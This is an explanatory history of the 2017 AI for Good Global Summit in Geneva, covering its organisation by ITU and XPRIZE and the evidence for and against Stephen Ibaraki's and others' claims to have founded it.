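# Stephen Ibaraki and the founding of the AI for Good Global Summit

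## The first AI for Good summit and the UN development goals

Stephen Ibaraki is a Canadian technology executive, investor and writer. Biographical notes often call him the founder of the AI for Good Global Summit, though others also have a claim to that title. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the XPRIZE Foundation first held the summit, a conference on using artificial intelligence (AI) for public benefit, in Geneva on 7-9 June 2017. According to a speaker biography on ITU's website, Ibaraki is a past president and board chair of the Canadian Information Processing Society (CIPS), Canada's national association for IT professionals. His posts at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, are better documented. *Stephen K Ibaraki*, a page in ACM's own records, lists him as co-chair of its Practitioner Board from 2016 to 2018. He also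 chairs REDDS Capital, a venture investment firm, according to a promotional profile on the CIPS website and the summit programme, both of which presumably took the title from him.

ITU, based in Geneva, is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Staff of its Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB), which supports its work on technical standards, helped organise the summit. XPRIZE is a US non-profit that runs prize competitions. Those that ITU listed as open in early 2017 ranged from a 30 million dollar lunar prize to a 1 million dollar prize for women's safety. One of them was the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a 5 million dollar contest for using AI on what XPRIZE, writing for ITU, called the world's grand challenges. Amir Banifatemi, who led the prize, later described it in his slides in *Roundtable on Global Initiative On AI and Data Commons* as "technology-specific" and "challenge-agnostic".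 XPRIZE specified the technology and left the choice of problem open, and the summit took much the same approach.

The problems came from the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015 and aim to reach by 2030. The goals cover poverty, hunger, health, education, equality, cities, climate and more, and are divided into 169 targets with about 230 indicators. ITU's case for applying AI to the goals was mostly about data. On its event page, ITU argued that people and machines now generate unprecedented amounts of data on health, commerce, communications and migration, and that AI can put it to use. According to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report*, Chaesub Lee, the director of TSB, saw a difficulty in that AI comes out of technical fields and cuts across subjects, while each development goal has its own ministries and UN agencies. Anyone who wanted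 to apply AI to hunger or health would need the agencies already working on those problems.

ITU signed up more of these agencies as the summit approached. When ITU (2017) announced the event on 23 March, as the first of an annual series, it named seven UN partners:

- OHCHR, the human rights office
- UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture
- UNICEF, the children's fund
- UNICRI, a research institute on crime and justice
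- UNIDO, the industrial development organisation
- UNITAR, the training and research institute
- UN Global Pulse, which works on big data

An ITU (2017) notice for briefings in New York on 20 April and in Geneva on 5 May named nine UN agencies, including two new additions, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO). By opening day the number had risen to "20 other" UN agencies, according to ITU's press release, *AI for Good Global Summit welcomes “new frontier” for sustainable development* (2017).

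The growth is probably real, but the numbers are somewhat uncertain. The March list began with the word "including", so it may have been incomplete. The figure of twenty is also hard to reconstruct. ITU's report lists only sixteen UN agencies as attending, counting ITU itself and leaving out a duplicate entry for UNIDO. A longer register of participating organisations in the same report adds several more, such as the refugee agency UNHCR and UN Women.

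### How the three days worked

The first day began with a half-hour welcome session, which Ibaraki moderated, according to ITU's day-by-day programme, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017). Keynotes followed from Rupert Stadler, then chief executive of Audi, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Three long plenary sessions filled the rest of the day, covering the current state of AI, what the next generation of systems might do, and how governments, companies, universities and civil society could work together. The last session also introduced the "breakthrough groups" that would meet over the next two days.

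There were 16 of these groups in four tracks, and the organisers ran the same cycle for each track:

1. A plenary session of 30 to 60 minutes introduced the theme.
2. Four breakthrough groups met in parallel for 90 minutes. Each had a panel of speakers and a question that ITU had published in the programme, and in most of them a UN agency took the lead.
3. The groups' rapporteurs, who noted the discussion and reported back, presented proposals to everyone in a half-hour plenary.

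Two tracks met on the second day and two on the third, and a closing session then drew on all the proposals. Intellectual Property Watch (2017), a news service that covered the event, also described common sessions and groups that reported back with suggested solutions. Four groups shared each half-hour reporting session, so each had only seven or eight minutes. ITU was still revising one group's question on opening day.

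ITU's report does not assign numbered goals to the tracks, but the subjects of the groups make most of the pairings fairly plain.

| Track | Breakthrough groups | Closest SDGs |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, ethics and societal challenges | Privacy and security; future of work; ethical development of AI; humans and machines | 8 (decent work), 16 (justice and institutions) |
| Common good and sustainable living | AI for prosperity; healthier citizens; social good data; smart cities | 1 (poverty), 3 (health), 8 (growth), 11 (cities) |
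| Capacity building and poverty reduction | Ending hunger; education; disaster prevention and relief; equality in access to AI | 2 (hunger), 4 (education), 10 (inequality), 11 and 13 (disasters and climate) |
| Investment, economic aspects and designing the future | Approaches by governments and industry; impact investment; indicators of success; roadmap for collaboration | 17 (partnerships) |

The two middle tracks matched particular development goals closely. The World Food Programme (WFP) and the agricultural development fund IFAD led the group on hunger, the World Health Organization (WHO) led the one on health, and UNESCO helped lead the one on education. The other two tracks were mainly about how to govern, fund and measure AI, and were much less closely tied to particular goals.

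### One group, from question to proposal

The "AI for prosperity" session drifted from the question in the programme: if automation raises output, how can societies stop the gains from going only to the owners of the machines, and how can developing nations keep developing?

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, moderated the panel. Some panelists addressed the question directly. Ankur Vora of the Gates Foundation expected AI to widen income gaps between countries considerably, as the Industrial Revolution had done, and wanted the UN and governments to develop policies in response. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, raised the idea of taxing AI to offset its effects on jobs, but the group reached no clear direction on it.

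Other panellists discussed the supply of experts and data. Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee proposed a pool of AI experts who would advise developing countries on a non-profit basis. Peter Lee of Microsoft pointed out that a face recognition model for Rio differs from one for Beijing or the United States, so each needs local data. Sam Molyneux of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative suggested that philanthropists or governments fund teams of top engineers, and asked for open, curated data.

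The result was a proposal for a new non-profit body, which might be an NGO, a government-funded organisation, a UN body or a mixture of these. It would choose projects according to real needs and humanitarian impact, and fund them. It would also gather the relevant datasets, make them easy for researchers anywhere to use, and pay teams to put solutions to work in the field. The proposal is reasonably concrete, but it doesn't address the question in the programme, because such a body could get more AI to poor countries but would do little about who owns the machines.

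### Benefits, risks and the AI of 2017

Speakers at the summit gave many examples of AI applied to development problems. John Quinn of Pulse Lab Kampala, a UN Global Pulse laboratory in Uganda, told the group on social good data about a prototype that converts local radio speech in Ugandan English, Acholi and Luganda into text, which analysts can use to follow topics relevant to the development goals. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft described models that predict cholera outbreaks early enough to send clean water or vaccines. Speakers also discussed what the tools could not yet do. Lars Bromley of UNOSAT, the UN's satellite imagery service, said that eight hours of automated classification might produce 80% of an answer, which a human analyst still had to clean up.

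UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed the main worry about development in his video address, saying that developing countries could gain from AI but also faced the highest risk of being left behind. ITU explained why in its report. AI needs large amounts of data, which come from mass digitisation, and that requires affordable broadband, which poor countries often lack. Universal broadband is also ITU's own mission, so the argument served its interests as host. Moustapha Cissé, a researcher at Facebook, was concerned about which problems people chose to work on. He contrasted the American debate about self-driving trucks, which affects some 3.5 million mostly male drivers, with the detection of whitefly on crops such as cassava, which he thought could improve the lives of around 30 million Ugandans.

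Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, warned that no multilateral standards covered military uses of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the story of King Midas to explain that highly capable machines will be very good at carrying out the purposes people give them, and that people have a long history of specifying purposes badly.

Two prominent researchers doubted that such machines were close. Gary Marcus of New York University said that progress towards "true AI" had flatlined, and estimated that machines could handle tasks that take a person about one second of thought. Bengio called the field "very, very far" from human-level AI and noted that nearly all its successes relied on supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled. These views date from 2017, and Marcus's one-second estimate in particular is now out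 of date.

### Who came, and who heard about it

ITU reported over 500 participants on site, 5,000 webcast connections, over 45 journalists and media coverage that reached over 100 million people. A year later, its slide deck *AI for Good Summit 2018 Overview* gave more exact figures of 499 participants from 93 countries, 32% of them women, and 47 accredited members of the press. Industry supplied 43% of participants, the UN and NGOs 29%, universities 13% and governments 9%. The government share is low for a UN event, which may help explain why the summit produced suggestions but no commitments by states.

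ITU now writes in *About us*, its history of the programme, that the first summit brought together "over 400 top-minds in AI". The number is compatible with the head count of 499, but the description is generous, since the participants included diplomats, aid workers, investors and exhibitors.

All these figures come from the organisers, but the media figure is less trustworthy than the attendance figures. The 2018 slides put it at 300 million, labelled "potential cumulative", which is three times the number in the official report for the same event. Measures of potential reach usually add up the audiences of all the outlets that ran a story, whether or not anyone read it.

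### What became of the proposals

The "Next steps" chapter of the official report contains no assignments, budgets or deadlines, and mostly lists what speakers wanted. Parker asked that engineers and social scientists design AI together. Lan Xue of Tsinghua University called for a global knowledge alliance so that countries would at least know the state of the technology. Thomas Wiegand of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute suggested machine learning in communications as a subject for technical standards. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington doubted that fixed rules could govern a technology that changes so fast. The more specific proposals are in the summaries of the breakthrough groups.

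One of these proposals clearly led to a result, the online AI Repository that ITU opened the following year. The group on approaches by governments and industry had suggested a repository of AI for Good case studies, activities and partnerships, which was among the proposals that needed the fewest resources. In its call for entries, *Tell the world about your AI for Good project*, ITU stated that creating the repository was an action item of the 2017 summit. ITU also presents the collection as a successor to the first summit on the *AI Repository* site. Contributors fill in a questionnaire and match their project to the SDGs, and ITU registers the projects it approves.

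ITU likely followed up on Wiegand's suggestion too, when it later set up a focus group on machine learning for 5G mobile networks. The group's work led to several technical standards. *AI For Good Global Summit*, a page by AI Commons, a non-profit project that grew out of the same circle, lists the group among the summit's tangible outcomes. The page does not mention Wiegand's remark, and ITU might well have taken up the subject anyway, since it writes telecommunications standards.

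The "AI for prosperity" proposal is harder to trace. After the 2018 summit, ITU's *‘Roadmap Zero’ to AI and data commons* described plans for shared collections of AI tools, datasets and expertise, and ITU (2019) still presented an "AI Commons" as something participants planned to build. Banifatemi lists Bengio, who had moderated the 2017 group, among the AI Commons founding team. According to Bengio in *AI Commons*, the project aimed to make the benefits of AI available to all by helping developers and organisations collaborate. The project closely resembles the 2017 proposal and shares one of its central people, but these sources don't establish that it grew out of the proposal or that it took on the funding role the group had in mind.

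The most ambitious idea was a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly. Marcus proposed it in the group on a roadmap for collaboration, which adopted it as one of its suggested strategies. *Panellists At UN*, Kenny's (2017) report for Intellectual Property Watch, featured a global research centre in its headline. ITU does not list such a centre among the initiatives it now credits to AI for Good.

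## Ibaraki's part in preparing and opening the summit

The fullest account of what Ibaraki did before the summit is *The summit of AI for social good*, which Dave O'Leary wrote for IT World Canada later in June 2017. O'Leary was a founding managing partner of Ibaraki's investment firm, REDDS, and sat on the ACM Practitioner Board that Ibaraki co-chaired. Ibaraki also wrote for IT World Canada. The note under the article gives O'Leary's position at REDDS, but O'Leary doesn't mention that Ibaraki belonged to the same firm.

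O'Leary also exaggerates the summit's reach, claiming that it touched more than 300 million people, influenced a billion and had a meaningful impact on 7.2 billion, nearly everyone alive at the time. Several steps in his account match ITU's records, so the exaggeration is no reason to reject all of it. But much of the account concerns meetings he may have known about only from Ibaraki, and on those it is little better evidence than Ibaraki's own word.

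### The UN and Audi, 2015 to early 2016

O'Leary's account begins in the 1980s, when Ibaraki became interested in AI and developed software for Atomic Energy of Canada. In 2012 he interviewed Jeff Dean of Google, who mentioned his interest in deep learning. Ibaraki later spent more than a year on research, mostly about AI, for a keynote at a software engineering conference in May 2016.

According to IT World Canada, Ibaraki took the subject to the UN while preparing that keynote. He did so during the 2015 review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development that began with summits in 2003 and 2005. O'Leary writes that the "President of the UN" invited Ibaraki to take part. The UN has no such office, so O'Leary presumably means the President of the General Assembly. In July 2015 Ibaraki "introduced AI into the review process", and in October he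 arranged a briefing on AI and big data for the technology heads of all UN agencies.

O'Leary cites no document for either of the 2015 steps, and the ITU records that name Ibaraki in 2016 and 2017 don't confirm them. A long biography on an ITU site, *Stephen Ibaraki*, includes his 14 Microsoft awards but neither step. However, it covers only "a few" of his positions, so the omission means little. O'Leary's vague wording is a bigger problem, because introducing AI into a review could mean getting a paragraph into the draft text or only making a comment from the floor.

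O'Leary writes that in early 2016 Ibaraki joined the Beyond Initiative, a private group of about 40 experts whom Audi's chief executive, Rupert Stadler, had brought together to discuss the social effects of AI. Ibaraki's biography on the ITU site also describes him as a founding member, but people usually supply such biographies themselves, so it adds little. ITU's later choice of Ibaraki to introduce Stadler at the summit is better evidence, since it would make sense if the two men already knew each other through Beyond. Ibaraki may also have recruited Stadler as a speaker, but O'Leary does not say so.

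### The introduction of XPRIZE to ITU

The most important claim about Ibaraki's part in founding the summit is that he introduced the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE to ITU. XPRIZE and ITU organised the summit together, so anyone who brought them together would have a good case for having helped to start it. O'Leary writes in IT World Canada that Ibaraki met ITU in May 2016 to discuss innovation and the importance of AI for the development goals, and that he "later" made the introduction because he saw how well the two fitted.

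The dates of the partnership are consistent with an introduction after the May meeting. XPRIZE had announced the prize in February 2016. On 13 September, ITU published an article on its blog under Ibaraki's name, which also appeared on the prize's site as XPRIZE's *Could technical standards for Artificial Intelligence help us achieve the Sustainable Development Goals?* In it he wrote that ITU had "recently" signed a partnership with the AI XPRIZE. The agreement would therefore have come within about four months of the meeting, which is quick but quite possible because its terms were modest. As XPRIZE described it that autumn, ITU would propose judges, suggest datasets and test environments, and offer mentors to the competing teams.

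Neither organisation names Ibaraki as the go-between, however. XPRIZE attributed the agreement to its own global, technical character and to a shared belief that the competition mattered, and mentioned Ibaraki only as the moderator of some forthcoming ITU talks. Promotional articles seldom credit go-betweens, so the omission is weak evidence against his having been one. His biography on the prize's site, XPRIZE's *Stephen Ibaraki*, is more likely to give him credit, but it lists the ITU events he chaired without mentioning the introduction. Around 2019, XPRIZE wrote in an article for ITU that the two organisations "came together" to create the summit, again without naming him.

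Another account conflicts with O'Leary's order of events. In AI Commons' *AI For Good Global Summit 2017*, an unnamed organiser who chaired the summit's "design and programming" recalls that XPRIZE designed its AI prize in 2015, and that a meeting of XPRIZE and ITU leaders in early 2016 laid the foundation for the summit. If so, XPRIZE and ITU were already talking before Ibaraki's meeting in May. The organiser was writing about five years after the first summit, and "early 2016" is imprecise. O'Leary wrote within weeks of the summit, but he had more reason to favour Ibaraki. Both accounts could be roughly right if, for example, Ibaraki put the prize team in touch with ITU's staff after the leaders had met.

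There is some circumstantial evidence on Ibaraki's side. He was vice-chair of the board of IP3, part of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), a federation of computing societies. According to XPRIZE (2016), IFIP also signed up to support the prize in 2016 on similar terms, with judges, mentors and technical experts. Two organisations where Ibaraki had contacts therefore joined the same competition in the same year. One would expect this if he was making introductions, but also if Banifatemi, the prize's leader, was approaching every large technical body he could find. The IFIP announcement quotes Banifatemi and IFIP's president and does not mention Ibaraki.

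It is plausible that Ibaraki made the introduction, but unconfirmed. If he did, he brought ITU a competition that needed judges and mentors, and someone still had to propose a conference. In the autumn of 2016, he and XPRIZE were both announcing a series of talks and a LinkedIn group, but neither had yet mentioned a summit.

### The talks of late 2016

ITU's records of the talks themselves are much better. The first talks were on 26 October 2016 in Hammamet, Tunisia, at the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which ITU holds every four years. ITU's standards sector was celebrating its 60th anniversary there. ITU's *Talks on Digital Financial Services (DFS)* (2016) lists Ibaraki as moderator of a session from 9:00 to 10:00, with speakers from the Tunisian Post and Safaricom, a Kenyan mobile operator. The AI session ran from 17:30 to 19:00 (ITU, 2016). A rough transcript, ITU's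 *World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly Artificial Intelligence Talks* (2016), confirms that he moderated it and opened it with a long talk. A contemporary report on the prize's site, XPRIZE's *A.I. Standards* (2016), also names him as moderator.

O'Leary describes this as chairing and keynoting "an entire day". He seems to have exaggerated, since the two sessions were at either end of the day and lasted two and a half hours in total.

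In November ITU held Kaleidoscope, its academic conference, in Bangkok. Closing slides from ITU (2016) list Ibaraki, affiliated with IFIP, as moderator of a special session on whether AI would be a "friendly companion or threatening conqueror". ITU's *Jules Verne's corner* says the session asked futurists to imagine how AI might help with environmental, economic and social problems. There is less evidence for his role at a third event, ITU Telecom World, also in Bangkok. XPRIZE announced beforehand that he would moderate talks there, and his biography on the prize's site later listed the event among those he had chaired.

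Some of these panellists were also on ITU's programme for the June 2017 summit, including Neil Sahota of IBM and Thomas Wiegand, who had both spoken in Hammamet, and Malavika Jayaram of Digital Asia Hub, who had spoken in Bangkok. The panels look like a small, early version of the summit, with Ibaraki as chair. He can't take credit for every name, though, since Wiegand had worked on ITU's video standards for years.

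### The steering committee

The strongest ITU record of Ibaraki's part in organising the summit is a short web page titled *Steering Committee*. It lists three people: Banifatemi, as the lead for the AI XPRIZE; Reinhard Scholl, deputy director of ITU's standardization bureau, TSB; and Ibaraki, as a "Social Entrepreneur and Futurist" and chair of REDDS Capital. Ibaraki was therefore the only one of the three who worked for neither XPRIZE nor ITU.

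The committee page is undated and doesn't describe what each member did. ITU writes that the members "include" these three, so there may have been others. Ibaraki's job title hints at the page's date. In early 2017 ITU's magazine still called him managing partner of REDDS Venture Investment Partners, while ITU's June programme described him as the committee page does. The page therefore probably dates from around the first summit or later, and it can't show when he joined.

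IT World Canada and the biography on the ITU site add that he was the summit's outreach chairman, a title that doesn't appear on the committee page. O'Leary says Ibaraki used his positions at ACM, IFIP and other bodies to help ITU and XPRIZE reach leading experts. This is plausible, since ITU's programme shows that ACM's president, Vicki Hanson, spoke on the first day and Andy Chen, board chair of the IEEE Computer Society, moderated a plenary on the third. But leaders of large computing societies are obvious guests for such an event, and the programme doesn't show who invited them.

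### The New York briefing

On 20 April 2017, ITU held a briefing on "AI for Good" at UN headquarters in New York. ITU's notice lists the time, 13:15 to 14:45, and an update on the summit, but no speakers. O'Leary writes that Ibaraki opened the briefing as keynote speaker and talked about using neural networks to track poverty and about automated diagnosis.

Two other pieces of evidence support his account. ITU's *In the News* (2017), a list of press coverage, includes the IFIP headline "IFIP AI Expert Stephen Ibaraki Chairs United Nations AI Briefing". IFIP was promoting one of its own officers, and the headline alone doesn't identify the briefing. The first slide of Ibaraki's talk in Geneva that June also has an older title, "ITU Briefing on 'Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Good'", above the new one. ITU had used exactly that name for its spring briefings in New York and Geneva, so he seems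 to have reused a deck he made for one of them. He therefore probably spoke in New York, though ITU's notice confirms only the event.

### The opening on 7 June

Ibaraki's role on the first morning is well documented. ITU's programme listed him for the welcome session and the introduction to Stadler's keynote, and ITU's transcript shows him asking people to take their seats, playing a video and explaining the plan for the three days. He told participants that the breakthrough groups would develop guidelines, although the programme called for near-term, practical applications.

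He then introduced four speakers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Peter Diamandis, the founder of XPRIZE, spoke by video. ITU's Secretary-General, Houlin Zhao, and XPRIZE's chief executive, Marcus Shingles, spoke in person. O'Leary lists the same four people but doesn't mention that two of them spoke by video.

Zhao thanked XPRIZE, the sponsors and Guterres for making the summit possible. He didn't mention Ibaraki, but he didn't mention Banifatemi or Scholl either, so the omission is weak evidence about Ibaraki's role. Zhao also described how AI had come to the attention of the UN's leaders. In early February 2017, Guterres called him, spoke for about 40 minutes and asked ITU for briefings on AI. The heads of UN agencies discussed the subject in March. Guterres also proposed a special advisory committee on AI, then suggested waiting until after the summit. This doesn't contradict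 O'Leary's story about 2015, but by the time of the summit Guterres was pressing the subject himself.

### What he argued about AI and the development goals

Ibaraki moderated the welcome session and kept to introductions. He set out his own views eight days later, on 15 June 2017, in a session on the role of the private sector at the WSIS Forum in Geneva. The date comes from his slides, *AI Trends and SDGs* (Ibaraki, 2017); the text of the speech is undated but refers to the summit "last week". *Artificial Intelligence for good* (Digital Watch, 2017) reports that he chaired another session later that morning, where he again argued that AI could help with the development goals and warned of its economic, cultural and social effects.

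Ibaraki's most interesting argument, in *AI Trends and SDGs*, is that the UN did not foresee what broadband, smartphones, social media or machine learning would do when it issued the SDGs' predecessors, the eight Millennium Development Goals, in 2000. "We missed so much in 2000", he said, and change was speeding up, so planners ought to ask what they were missing now. This is a reasonable case for taking AI seriously in development planning, but it isn't evidence of what AI will do for a particular goal.

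For that he had a list of examples:

- **Poverty (SDG 1):** satellite images and neural networks can map poverty where collecting data on the ground is slow or dangerous.
- **Health (SDG 3):** automated diagnosis can extend medical care to remote regions.
- **Education (SDG 4):** AI methods can help find out which parts of large development programmes cause improvements.
- **Work and growth (SDG 8):** AI combined with electronic commerce can open up new forms of micro-finance and micro-work.
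- **Cities and climate (SDGs 11 and 13):** AI can help curb urban greenhouse gas emissions.

He added that UN agencies would have to cooperate, for instance ITU with the WHO on health and with the ILO on automation.

The poverty example is the strongest because it rests on a study and a named method, though a better map of poverty helps only if somebody acts on it. Several of the others are closer to hopes. Earlier that year, in ITU News' *AI for social good* (2017), he had gone through all 17 goals, and some entries contain little argument. For reduced inequality (SDG 10), he proposed devices that correct disabilities and give people "super senses". Help for disabled people would fit the goal well, but enhanced senses would probably go first to those who could pay for them, and so might well increase inequality.

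Some of his figures are imprecise too. One slide puts the share of US jobs that can be automated at 58%, citing the consultancy McKinsey. An appendix to the same deck splits this into 45% that can be automated "now" and another 13% that could be if machines come to process language as well as the average person. According to ITU's rough transcript, he had told the audience in Hammamet that experts had not expected a machine to beat a champion at the board game Go until 2025. By June 2017 he was giving the year as 2040.

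Ibaraki discussed the risks of AI at some length, including job losses, biased algorithms, unclear liability for accidents and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity concerned him most, because connected devices were spreading faster than people could secure them. His main remedy was international cooperation, including technical standards, which he thought could spread the benefits of AI around the world. He did not explain how standards would reduce hunger or improve schools. In his September 2016 article, he had conceded that attempts to agree on international AI standards had not yet made significant progress.

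He may not have written all of this himself. The speech's first three sentences are nearly identical to sentences in ITU's notice for the spring briefings. They include the argument about unprecedented quantities of data, which ITU also made on the summit's page.

The earliest of these texts, a September 2016 article under Ibaraki's name, already has the main sentence, that AI "will be central to the achievement of" the development goals. This suggests that ITU's later case for its summit came from him. But the article appeared on ITU's blog and partly describes ITU's own plans, so ITU's staff may have drafted or edited it. XPRIZE's article on the partnership, from about the same time, also has a passage on "mapping poverty from space" that matches his speeches almost word for word. Ibaraki, ITU and XPRIZE were evidently sharing text by the autumn of 2016, and it is hard to tell who wrote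 which parts.

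## Who is credited as founder

ITU and XPRIZE mostly credit the summit to themselves as organisations, while speakers' biographies credit individuals. Biographies of at least five people call them a founder, co-founder or co-creator of the summit or of the wider AI for Good programme: Ibaraki, Amir Banifatemi, Reinhard Scholl, Frederic Werner and Neil Sahota.

### The organisations' accounts

ITU writes in its history of the programme that it established AI for Good in 2017 and that the "spark" came from its collaboration with the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE. XPRIZE describes a larger role for itself in an article on ITU's site from about 2019, writing that it had launched the prize to accelerate "the AI for Good movement" and that it and ITU then came together to "co-create and launch" the summit. AI Commons dates the start to 2016, when the two partners decided that a gathering on the subject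 would be timely, but does not name who suggested it. Some later accounts leave out XPRIZE, including *What is Artificial Intelligence "good" for?* (2025), in which the news outlet GZERO Media credits the launch to ITU alone.

The joint version matches documents from the time. In March 2017, ITU announced that it and XPRIZE were organising the summit, and the heads of both organisations signed the foreword to the official report. But organisations tend to focus on themselves when they write their histories, so these accounts don't rule out that someone outside both had the idea.

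ITU's history page doesn't mention Ibaraki, although it includes a long list of staff and "programme curators". His absence is more significant because the page's biographies give founding credit to Werner and Banifatemi. However, the page has no list of founders, and both men appear on it because of their current work. Werner is in charge of strategy and operations for AI for Good, and Banifatemi is one of the curators.

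The unsigned recollection on AI Commons of how the summit began also omits Ibaraki. It thanks six people for their part in the planning, including Scholl and Werner, and another six for their foresight and wisdom. The writer is probably Banifatemi, because the writer recalls chairing the summit's programming and ITU lists Banifatemi as chairman of the 2017 programme committee. If so, the recollection is not an independent check on Ibaraki's role, since Banifatemi also claims credit for founding the summit.

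### The titles in the biographies

O'Leary was already calling Ibaraki the summit's "founder" in an IT World Canada article in June 2017. But in the same article O'Leary also called Ibaraki "a key contributor" and a "founding member", and thanked the leaders of XPRIZE and ITU for laying the foundation.

Two biographies on ITU's sites also call Ibaraki the summit's founder. The one on ITU's Digital World site describes him as "founder, founding chairman outreach, founding member steering committee". It mentions the summit's 47 media representatives but still lists him as co-chair of the ACM Practitioner Board, so it was probably written between June 2017 and some time in 2018. The one on ITU's main site is presumably later, because it lists him as a past chair of that board. It has "Founder AI for Good Global Summit" next to his name at the top.

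His author page at IT World Canada gives his title as "Founder chair outreach", which could mean that he founded the summit and chaired its outreach, or only that he was the first chair of the outreach committee. The early biography on the Digital World site lists "founder" and "founding chairman outreach" as separate titles, so the word "founder" can't be explained simply as a shortened form of the outreach title.

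The titles of the other four are mostly more recent:

- **Scholl:** The Group on Earth Observations, an intergovernmental partnership, called him "Co-founder and Managing Director" of the AI for Good platform in GEO's *Reinhard Scholl*, a profile for a symposium in June 2023. A profile for a Vienna energy and climate forum, IVECF's *Mr. Reinhard Scholl*, also calls him a co-founder and dates his time as managing director to 2017-2023. It appears to be from about 2024.
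- **Banifatemi:** He is "co-founder and curator" of the summit in Falling Walls' *Amir Banifatemi*, an undated profile by a science foundation from his time at XPRIZE. A later one, Leonardo/ISAST's *Amir Banifatemi*, goes further and credits him with having "initiated the AI for Good movement" and partnered with ITU to create the summit.
- **Werner:** ITU calls him a "co-creator" of the summit, and GZERO Media called him "a summit co-founder" in July 2025.
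- **Sahota:** According to Stanford Law School's *Neil Sahota*, an undated speaker page, he "cofounded the UN's AI for Good Initiative".

None of this shows that any of the five disputes another's claim. The titles refer to slightly different things, since a summit, a platform, an initiative and a movement can have different founders. ITU has published biographies that list Ibaraki as founder, Werner as co-creator and Banifatemi as co-founder. Its staff may have seen no conflict between these titles, or may never have compared them.

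### How the titles spread

Speakers usually supply their own biographies, and event organisers post them with few changes. Other organisers then copy the text, and encyclopedia entries may cite it. A title can therefore appear on many websites even if the speaker is its only source.

The wording of Ibaraki's biographies makes it fairly clear that they share a source. The biography on ITU's main site, his author page at IT World Canada and *Planet Reset Post 2020*, a 2020 event page by the IEEE society TEMS, all call him "globally unique" and sum up his positions with the same odd acronym, BE-SUNIS. The numbers also grow from one version to the next. ITU's version says he influenced over 10 trillion dollars of investment through more than 100 engagements, while the IEEE version gives over 100 trillion dollars and 300 engagements. The version from the events company Terrapinn gives 5,000 engagements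 a year.

In September 2019, Frits Bussemaker posted a biography of Ibaraki on the site of the Institute for Accountability in the Digital Age that calls him "the founder" of the summit. Bussemaker had been a deputy chairman of the outreach committee under Ibaraki, so he was in a position to know. But the text is a standard career summary and includes none of Bussemaker's own recollections, so he may only have posted what he was given.

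The same caution applies to the others. World AI Cannes, a conference, opens its profile of Sahota with almost the same words as Stanford's. GZERO Media interviewed Werner, but its reporter could easily have taken the title from him or from ITU. Counting websites is therefore a poor way to choose between the claims. An account of what the claimant did, from a participant with no tie to the claimant, would be much better evidence.

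### Three billion people

The biographies also make very large claims about reach. Terrapinn credits Ibaraki with efforts that "reach over 3 billion globally", and APB, a speakers' agency, describes AI for Good as "impacting over 3 billion people". *Neil Sahota*, a podcast's guest profile, credits the initiative with an impact on more than 1.4 billion people through over 500 projects. None of the three sources explains its figure, and the figures in two founders' biographies differ by about a factor of two for the same initiative.

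According to the summit report, media coverage reached over 100 million people, about a thirtieth of the number in Ibaraki's biographies. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the report covers one event and the biographies may cover years of work. The official figure was also rough, because ITU's Secretary-General, Houlin Zhao, announced it in the closing session, before anyone could have counted all the coverage. ITU now puts the programme's active community at over 37,000 contributors.

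O'Leary's figure of 300 million matches the potential media reach given in ITU's later slides, so he may have got it from the organisers. But nothing similar supports his much larger claims of influence and impact.

Reaching people is also different from affecting them. Someone who half-listens to a radio item about the summit counts towards its reach, whereas a claim of impact should mean that something in that person's life changed. The inflated numbers don't disprove anyone's founder title, but they suggest that nobody checked these biographies closely before publishing them.

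### What the five did in 2017

ITU's 2017 programme lists Ibaraki as "Social Entrepreneur and Futurist" and chair of REDDS Capital, not as founder. This is only weak evidence against calling him the founder, because the programme doesn't list anyone else as a founder of the summit either, and few people would describe themselves as the founder of an event that was just starting.

ITU's committee lists and its rough transcript of the last session, *Closing Session* (2017), are more useful.

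| Person | Affiliation | Committee posts in 2017 | Other recorded work | Thanked by name at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibaraki | REDDS | Steering committee; chairman of outreach | Moderated the welcome session | By the heads of XPRIZE and ITU |
| Banifatemi | XPRIZE | Steering committee; chairman of programme | Led the AI XPRIZE | By the heads of XPRIZE and ITU |
| Scholl | ITU | Steering committee; deputy chairman of outreach | Contact for the official invitation | By the head of XPRIZE |
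| Werner | ITU | None listed | Presented the outcomes the following week | No |
| Sahota | IBM | Deputy chairman of outreach | Spoke in a plenary on the third day | No |

ITU probably drew up the committee list in its summit report around March 2017, with Ibaraki already on the steering committee, and did not add him at the end as a courtesy. Besides ITU, the list names seven UN bodies on the programme committee, the same seven that ITU had announced as partners that March, before others joined. It also uses Ibaraki's older job title at REDDS.

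His connections may have brought in money too. Elim Kay, one of his deputies on the outreach committee, was a founding managing partner of REDDS and chief executive of the Kay Family Foundation, a gold sponsor of the summit. It seems likely that the sponsorship came through Ibaraki or his firm, though ITU doesn't say how it found its sponsors.

Banifatemi probably had the most influence over the content, as chairman of a programme committee that included Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig, the director of research at Google. He apparently didn't use a founder title at the time either. ITU's *Amir Banifatemi*, a biography from around the first summits, describes him as leading the AI XPRIZE and managing two venture funds, but doesn't mention the summit. Scholl seems to have run much of the work inside ITU. He was the contact for the official invitation that ITU sent to member states and other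 members on 20 April.

There is less evidence from 2017 for Werner. Digital Watch reports that he presented the summit's results the following week, in the session that Ibaraki chaired, so he was involved by then. Staff often do a great deal of work on an event without appearing on its committees. ITU's *Committees* for 2018 lists him on the steering committee with Scholl and Banifatemi, and Ibaraki on the programme and outreach committees.

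Sahota's title may have a simpler origin in an ITU list that named him, Scholl, Kay and Bussemaker as "Founders and Deputy Chairmen" of the outreach committee. The heading most naturally means that they founded the committee, but someone listed under it could easily have started calling himself a co-founder of the whole initiative. Oddly, ITU lists Ibaraki there only as "Chairman".

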